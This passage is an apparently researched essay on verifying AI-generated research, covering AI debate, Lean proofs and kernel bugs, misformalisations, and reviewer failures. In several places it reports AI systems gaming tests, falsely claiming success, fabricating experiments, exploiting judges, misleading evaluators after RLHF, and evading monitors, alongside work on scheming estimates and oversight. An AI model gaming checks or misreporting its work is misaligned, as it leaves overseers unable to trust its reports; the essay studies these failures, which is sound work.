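The improvements for people and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. So was the drop for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that did no better than guessing after the debates. The changes for the other AI judges could be due to chance. People who talked to a single consultant did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The result for human judges is encouraging but modest. After the debate, 42% of individual judges still chose the false statement. Their accuracy had started below 50%, so they had more room to improve than those who talked to a consultant. Judging by the percentages, only about 92 people judged alone in this condition, too few to be sure that they ended up better than chance. Voting helped more than discussion, since groups who discussed the debate afterwards were no more accurate than before they talked.

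Discussion could even do harm when the judges were AI models. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which were instructed to hold a false belief, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones.

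Other recent work suggests that debate's usefulness depends on how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four did worse as the stronger system improved.

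Developers can also train models on the judge's decisions, but this can reward models for manipulating the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 experiments on such training. In one, by Wells and colleagues, the training made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues, models trained through debate exploited such weaknesses less than models trained in the usual way on an AI's ratings.

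### Which AI-generated claims suit each method

An adversarial collaboration is worth the effort only for an important claim that competent people dispute and that a feasible test could settle. An AI system's new explanation for a disease might qualify if it contradicted one that a laboratory had defended for years. Someone would have to defend the AI's explanation, agree to the test and take responsibility for the result. The method makes no sense for an invented reference or a wrong percentage, which one person can check in minutes, and it is far too slow for checking hundreds of new proofs at a time.

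Debate suits a narrow question with two possible answers, where the evidence is too long for the judge to read but short passages from it can settle the question. A good example is whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. AI reviewers often miss unsupported citations because they don't open the cited paper, whereas two debaters with access to it could each quote the passage that best supports their side. Debate is less suitable for a long proof whose flaw neither debater can find, or for a question the judge could answer just as well alone.

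Both methods need an existing disagreement. Kahneman and Killingsworth both assumed that an average was enough to describe how happiness changes with income, and they questioned this only because their conclusions conflicted. If Killingsworth had also found a plateau for everyone, the two papers would have seemed to confirm each other, and nobody would have proposed a collaboration.

Assigning one model to disagree in an AI debate doesn't guarantee that either side has the right answer. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, one of the two statements was always true. With a real AI-generated claim, both the claim and the alternative may be false, and the judge would then have no correct option to choose.

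## Claims backed by evidence a machine can check

Refereeing, red teams and debate all depend on someone's judgement of an argument, which can be slow, expensive and wrong. Another approach is to make authors supply evidence that takes little judgement to check. For a theorem, that evidence is a formal proof, written in a language so precise that a program can verify every step, and for an experiment it is the code, the data and a log of everything the researchers ran. Anyone who repeats the check should get the same answer, however convincing the author sounds.

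Backing a claim with evidence a machine can check moves much of the work from the reader to the author. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, describes an example in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026). He had sent a journal a long proof that no 3×3 magic square (a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals have the same sum) can consist of nine different square numbers. Claimed proofs for this problem almost always contain a hidden error, and few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer therefore advised Fukui to formalise the argument in the proof assistant Lean, with the help of AI agents, instead of looking for an error in it.

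Fukui had never used Lean, and after several months still could not get one step to pass its check. The manuscript had shown that certain expressions were not squares as polynomials, but the argument needed them never to take a square value. The first condition does not guarantee the second, since t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a square number, at t = 0. Fukui, not Lean, noticed the mistake, after having to write the missing claim down as a separate assumption.

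Formal proofs can also settle cases that referees cannot. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof ran to about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were reportedly only "99% certain" and could not check all the computations. Hales started a project to formalise the whole proof, and the project finished in 2014.

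### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains both the statement of a theorem and its proof. Authors usually write the proof as a series of commands, which Lean expands into a fully explicit argument. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, if the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, regardless of how the author found the proof.

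Readers therefore don't have to trust the author or most of Lean's software. If a faulty command generates a bad argument, the kernel should reject it. Lean lets authors leave gaps by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, but it treats each gap as an extra axiom. A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader can see whether the proof relies on any beyond Lean's three standard ones.

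The kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one the author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example on the Xena blog in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes a short Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because to compile a statement Lean checks only that it makes grammatical sense.

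### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers and equals zero at every negative even integer. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that all the function's other zeros have a real part of 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers the analogous hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family.

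Alpöge published 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. According to Maier, the note says that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument and that a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages. At the First Proof referees' pace of about a day and a half for up to 12 pages, refereeing it would take more than 30,000 days of expert work.

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The day after it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and answered each question in turn:

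| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools, comparator and con-leche, matched the proved theorem to Mathlib's statement |
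| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's own kernel and several separately written ones accepted the proof |

In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the library's value for zeta there is arbitrary. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Fukui reports that Buzzard and a fellow mathematician noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this arbitrary value. If the value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Loeffler and Stoll, whose project *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) included a formal statement of the hypothesis, showed that the value is about −0.98.

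A reader who still doubts the definition of zeta can check a consequence that doesn't involve zeta. Volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality is that, for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577.

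Compiling a formal proof takes no judgement, but it can require a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides an exported copy of the proof that others can check without compiling anything. The fastest method takes less than four minutes on a machine that can run 64 threads at once, but needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

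A misleading definition could easily go unnoticed in seventeen million lines of code. For example, the code could define a simpler function, call it zeta and prove something easy about it. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statements and relied only on Mathlib. The two tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved those exact statements, with every term meaning the same thing in both.

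**Kernel bugs.** In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel failed to check part of certain complicated definitions. Someone could hide an invalid expression there and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

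The false proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's own because its author had copied that part of the design. Running several kernels therefore gives less protection if they share code or are out of date.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory behind that proof is consistent. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof eliminates programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but that the compiler that turns it into a working program could still have bugs. The developers therefore added con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language.

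Claude helped both to find the Riemann proof and to check it. It wrote con-leche under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner and helped Sutherland run the tests. Claude's dual role matters less than it would in an ordinary review, because people can repeat the tests without any AI, and a human programmer wrote nanoda. Breitner also reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

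The communities issued their certificate before the slowest tests had finished. On the morning of 22 November, Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported copy, although it had already accepted all 175,187 files of the original code one by one. No test rejected the proof. On 25 November, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, and Fukui reports that independent checks with six kernels were complete the next day.

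### A 940-page human proof on the same day

Also on 20 November, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo had used no AI. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, wrote that Brian Conrad had been examining the work for months and had given extensive feedback, and that it looked good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text.

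The draft was 940 pages long. About eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

This suggests that AI reviewers can find faults in a few hours that an expert did not find in months. But Masullo was still incorporating Conrad's feedback, so Conrad may already have known about some of the problems. AI reviewers also often raise false objections to mathematics, and a real fault may be repairable, so someone who understands the subject has to judge each objection. The Lean checks on Alpöge's proof left no such objections to judge.

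Masullo's draft does have the advantage that people can read it. At the time of the release, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain Alpöge's proof from beginning to end. The first guides for human readers have since appeared. One is 265 pages long and reduces the central inequality to 13 assumptions that it does not prove.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most AI-generated mathematics doesn't get this much attention. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9% of them.

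Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two used.

Buzzard notes that around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code and that none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is only weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so even if Lean code made no difference, the mistake would probably have been in a manuscript without it.

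Lean code that accompanies a manuscript may also prove less than the manuscript does. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a machine had checked its main result.

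More than a month after the release, nobody had systematically asked Buzzard's four questions about many of these manuscripts. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. Someone still has to confirm what the formal statement means and then run the tests, which are largely automatic.

### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

Even experts often produce misformalisations, which are formal statements that differ in meaning from the informal ones. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 recent papers in the journal. The team, which included Buzzard, reviewed each statement in depth and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The audits revealed mistakes in the formalisations of 11 papers (22%).

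That 22% is a minimum for the errors left after expert review, because the audits may have missed some too. The statements were also relatively easy. The team sorted all 207 papers the journal had published in the period into five categories of difficulty, and 36 of the 50 it chose were in the easiest.

In another seven papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem gives an upper bound on a positive quantity in terms of log ℓ, where ℓ describes the size of certain sets. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero and the bound cannot hold, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. A human reader would probably assume this without noticing, but in Lean the author has to state it.

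The same paper reports on Formal Conjectures, a repository of Lean statements, mainly of open problems. By 2 October 2026 it contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. If every fix had corrected a different statement, 14% of the statements would have been wrong at some point. The true share could be lower, because some statements may have needed several fixes, or higher, because the count leaves out unnoticed errors.

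A finished proof rules out some of these errors, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. This helps with theorems that are hard to state. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have left the list incomplete and the theorem false.

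A proof gives no warning if the statement is true but weaker than intended. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about random quantities that arrive one at a time, each with an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand. The Lean version mistakenly required each quantity to be known beforehand as well. A known quantity equals its expected value, so every quantity had to be zero, and the theorem applied to nothing of interest. The proof was valid, and the project's developers later corrected the statement.

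Qiu and colleagues collected 197 statements from 18 Lean projects and asked six language models whether each one matched its informal source; 110 did not. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 56% for answering "no match" every time. The researchers had looked for statements that developers later corrected, so the high share of mismatches is not typical of Lean projects. The reference answers came mostly from another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, with a person deciding only the cases Astra was unsure about, so some of them may be wrong.

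Fixing the statement before anyone has a proof to defend is safest. Alpöge did not choose the wording of the Riemann hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to make the proof easier. Most new results have no statement fixed in advance, because researchers decide what to prove as they go along. Even a famous problem can take a lot of work to state. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain.

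### A correct Lean proof beside a different written one

A written proof can be wrong even when a verified Lean theorem matches its claim. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the proof into Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

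A system that translates a proof into Lean is usually judged by whether the kernel accepts the result, so it has an incentive to repair or replace a bad argument without mentioning it. When that happens, the Lean file confirms the claim but not the argument the user supplied.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives up to any order m using derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. The closest Lean versions are weaker because they need derivatives up to order m + 5. They need the extra derivative because the Lean proof sums a series whose terms shrink like the fourth power of the frequency, rather than the third power as in the written proof. The Lean proof also uses a different bound on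 the effect of pressure and a different argument for it.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The differences between the two hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether solutions can break down. They do matter to anyone who wants to learn from the argument, and to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma, because no machine has checked the version in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers still need ordinary peer review.

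They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No computer can do that for every program. But this result is about methods that would work for every possible text. People regularly prove that particular programs stop, and comparing one paper with its Lean code can be quite easy. When the researchers pointed GPT-6 Astra to the lemma about derivatives, it found the discrepancy in less than four minutes.

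Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no written proof. The problem will come up again as people write explanations of the 17 million lines, because the Lean certificate will not cover those explanations.

### Code, data and logs

Outside mathematics, there is no proof-checking kernel to verify a result, but an author can still supply the code, data and logs behind it. Luo and colleagues studied automated research systems and found that some made up data. They also identify four faults that such records can expose: choosing favorable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing a performance metric, and running many experiments but reporting only the best.

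A paper alone is not enough evidence because it can leave out failed attempts. Suppose a system tries 20 useless variations of a method, each with an independent 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that reports only the best variation may contain no false sentence about it, and a reviewer would need a complete log to see that the system tried 19 others.

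*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 version of Luo's study with somewhat higher figures than the 2025 version. A language model that looked for the four faults was right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone and 81.5% of the time when it also had the records. The researchers built the test cases themselves, so accuracy on real papers could differ.

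Even with full records, nearly one verdict in five was wrong. Unlike Lean's kernel, the model still had to understand the code and recognise what was wrong with it. Finding simple mismatches between a paper and its code takes less judgement. Liu and colleagues describe an evaluation of the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Coding errors caused five of its 12 proposed experiments to fail, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. A program that reruns the code and compares its output with the paper could catch many such errors, much as Skepthical recalculates a paper's percentages.

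Rerunning an analysis doesn't catch mistakes that are in the code as well as the paper. It would not have exposed the main fault in Hehman's study of police killings, which was the choice of what to measure. Authors may also be reluctant to share their records, and the code they do share may not work, as the ERROR reviewer of Cikara's study found.

Records can also be fake. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Asking for logs would make faking harder, but a system that can invent an experiment can probably invent a log. An invented formal proof fails when someone runs the kernel, and an invented computer experiment should fail when someone reruns it. But if the data come from patients or a laboratory, rerunning the analysis only confirms the calculation, so a checker has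 to go back to the original records or repeat the study.

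## The argument that surviving errors are those reviewers cannot see

Checkers remove only the errors they can find, so work that has passed many checks may still contain many errors of other kinds. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in May 2026 that this could be disastrous in research on AI safety. They were examining a plan to hand much of that research to AI agents. Each generation of agents would study how to make the next one safe and help estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. Developers would deploy the next generation if the estimate was low enough.

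Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They worry that honest but mistaken research could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe.

### Tasks on which human judgement is unreliable

A "crisp" task, such as proving a theorem, has a result that experts can reliably agree on. A "fuzzy" task has no clear criteria for success, but it may still be easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't say exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, despite a lack of evidence for it.

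Deciding what an experiment implies is a crucial task of this kind in safety research. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can conclude about the powerful system from the results.

Human researchers get such judgements wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors in AI-generated research may be harder to catch:

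- Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. Where people judge badly, this training rewards work that only looks right.
- AI agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer may not think to look for this.
- Copies of one model share the same training, so many papers may contain the same mistake.
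- Agents can write more than people can read carefully, and a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections between its parts.
- Future agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

AI systems already produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

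Other sciences can tolerate some undetected errors because later work tends to expose them. Physicists gave up the aether after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. This process works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In AI safety, an error could go unnoticed until a dangerous system is deployed, which would be too late.

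Sound papers can also together support a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the initial chance of scheming is 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the chance of scheming is still 50%. The overall chance is then about 10%, although no paper contains an error that a referee could point to.

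### How revision removes visible errors and keeps hidden ones

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 papers. Of these, 600 are sound, 300 have an error the reviewer can see, and 100 have an error the reviewer can't. The reviewer passes 700 papers, and the system revises the other 300 until they pass too.

| | First submission | After revision, if all 300 errors are fixed | After revision, if 200 are fixed and 100 are hidden |
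|---|---|---|---|
| Papers passed | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong papers among them | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Error rate among passed papers | 14.3% | 10% | 20% |

The system might hide an error by replacing a wrong calculation with a vague appeal to standard results. If it does this in more than one revision in seven, the error rate among passed papers rises even as the pass rate goes from 70% to 100%. The review is still useful, because 400 of the original drafts were wrong. But the pass rate is a poor measure of how many errors remain, and the same reviewer would find none of them on a second look.

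In Litvak's test, for example, an author who fixed every planted error that any AI system caught would still have seven left, all omissions.

Some AI systems generate fresh answers until one passes, which has a similar effect. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, about 5% of passing answers are wrong. If only one attempt in 100 is correct, 83% of passing answers are wrong. For *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had passed on mathematical problems. The more attempts a problem had needed, the more often the passing answer was wrong, and AI judges underestimated how often passing answers were wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in computer programs that passed their tests but contained subtle bugs. If a wrong answer does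 enough harm compared with the benefit of a right one, it is best to make no attempts at all.

Limiting the number of attempts keeps the problem small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that, over *N* attempts, a checker with an average miss rate of *m* lowers the success rate by at most *N* × *m*, compared with one that never passes a wrong answer. With a miss rate of 1%, five attempts lower the success rate by at most five percentage points, but for 200 attempts the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Knowing how many drafts or attempts came before the submitted one would therefore help an editor.

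Authors can already use AI reviewers in this way, with mixed success. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had a model revise 984 papers over ten rounds in response to AI reviews. The revisions could raise the overall score of 36% of the papers, but only in specific scenarios. The same model acted as reviewer and editor, which may have made the task easier. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a rewrite could change a paper's scores even when it did not change the reported science. Stricter instructions lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points without consistently making the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric.

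### Training on approval and the dispute over its effects

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training for approval hides errors. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the ratings, and they then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

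Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the programs, they replaced ratings with a simple test that resembled how people checked code. They then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

The training barely improved accuracy, but people became more likely to accept wrong work. In two versions of the story task, their miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

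Later work has cast serious doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind them and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

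Wen and colleagues responded in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that shortening texts is common in such training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to simulate people who don't have time to check a long source.

This defence narrows the finding. The experiment is reasonable evidence of what happens when a model trains on the approval of a checker who can't see the source, but poor evidence about RLHF in general. The narrower finding still matters, because many AI reviewers never open the papers that a manuscript cites. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking distinguishes a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced, and that people collecting ratings for training usually skip this expensive step.

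Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that feedback from ordinary users has already had this effect in commercial systems. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes one way this can happen. People prefer answers that agree with them, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the language model more likely to accept a false premise.

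### Fabricated papers that AI reviewers accepted

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write AI research papers reporting experiments that never took place. It used five strategies, including claiming huge improvements, choosing flattering comparisons and hiding a gap in a proof. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored the papers. The researchers set the score needed for acceptance by having the same models review 200 real submissions to the conference ICLR.

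The widely quoted 82% acceptance rate is for papers that claimed huge improvements, under the looser of two thresholds. Under the stricter threshold, which matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, the reviewers accepted 67% of those papers and between 32% and 54% of the papers that used one of the other strategies.

The reviewers often detected problems. The one that flagged the most papers, o3, raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of them, depending on the strategy, but gave passing scores to between a quarter and half of those it flagged. The researchers then told the reviewers to look for fabrication in a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers flagged by at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate under the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. When asked to label each paper as fabricated or not, o3 was right 67%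 of the time, and the other two did no better than guessing.

This only partly supports the argument that surviving errors are invisible to reviewers. Many of these papers passed because a reviewer's concerns had too little effect on its score. Requiring a senior reviewer's approval for any paper flagged for integrity concerns, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, could stop some of them. The reviewers were also older models that read each paper once and could not run code. But GPT-5 received no feedback from the reviewers, so a fraudster who revised each paper until it passed would probably get more papers accepted.

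### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask what happens if both sides keep adjusting. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly for acceptance. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and superficial signs of quality. Let *x* be the share of authors who aim mainly for acceptance, and *y* the share of reviews that are superficial. With the numbers that Liu and colleagues chose as an illustration:

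author's gain from aiming for acceptance = −0.1 + 0.4*y*

reviewer's gain from superficial reviewing = −0.2 + 0.4*x*

Authors therefore benefit from aiming for acceptance once more than 25% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers benefit from reviewing superficially once more than half of authors aim for acceptance, because those authors' submissions add to the workload. When both thresholds are exceeded, the two behaviours reinforce each other and the community settles into superficial research and superficial review, whereas below both it settles into exploratory research and careful review.

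The acceptance rate is 65% in both outcomes, but the scientific value per submission is 40% lower in the superficial one (0.39 instead of 0.65). That loss follows from the assumption that an accepted superficial paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, the value per submission would rise to 0.78. The model shows how scientific value could decline without a drop in publication figures, but it isn't evidence that this is happening at any conference.

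It also suggests why small reforms might fail. Careful audits are certain to reverse an established superficial outcome only if they cover more than 75% of submissions. The alternative is to pay careful reviewers more than 0.2, on a scale where an acceptance is worth 1 to its author. A temporary payment can be enough if it lasts until careful reviewing and exploratory research sustain each other.

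### Checkable tasks and better-equipped reviewers

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that much of the research is easier to judge than they fear. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) argues that a lot of experimental work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith accepts that some other kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. Formal proofs are easier to check than experimental work, but they only apply to claims that someone can state formally.

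Reviewers can also adapt, because the errors they can see depend partly on what they are given. Luo and colleagues found that their AI judge did much better when it had a project's logs and code, and they want journals and conferences to require both with every paper by an automated research system. Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose exercises in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another tries to find them with AI help. These exercises would show which kinds of error each review process misses, but only among the kinds the first team thought to hide.

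The strongest practical reply so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, teams of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, invented facts and a tendency to agree with users. The agents proposed training methods, tried them out and improved them based on their scores on several public tests.

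For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on another test that the agents never saw. This guards against the selection effect, because agents can't keep revising until they pass a hidden test. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers proposed ideas, the best AI method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because each human idea got one try while the best AI method was chosen from about 150.

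A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The true number may be higher because the monitor, which also used Claude Opus 4.8, could flag only the cheating it recognised.

The study shows that AI agents can do useful safety research when a test decides whether they succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose such tasks partly because the objection from Bowkis and colleagues applies least to them. They warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, or whether the methods harm abilities other than mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The agents also did not have to decide whether good scores on these tests mean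 that a more capable model is safe to deploy, a kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues consider unreliable.

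## Whether reviewers defer to confidence, fluency and reputation

Reviewers miss some errors because they can't detect them, and others because they don't check. A reviewer who defers accepts a claim because of its source, confidence or polish rather than its evidence. If a reviewer finds 60% of the errors in the claims they check, but takes half of all claims on trust, they find only 30% of the errors overall. Their signature on the report doesn't show which claims they checked. If they mostly trust claims that sound certain, confidently stated errors are the most likely to get through.

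Whether reviewers defer to confidence, fluency and reputation matters when choosing between human and AI checkers. People who favor human experts assume that they will contradict a famous colleague or a fluent machine when the evidence requires it, while those who favor AI reviewers assume that nothing inhibits a model from doing so.

Deferring to a famous author can be reasonable, because the name is evidence if that author's papers are right more often than other people's. But the editor can see the name too. If a referee lets it influence the report, the editor may mistake its influence for a second, independent reason to accept the paper.

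### Famous authors and unknown ones

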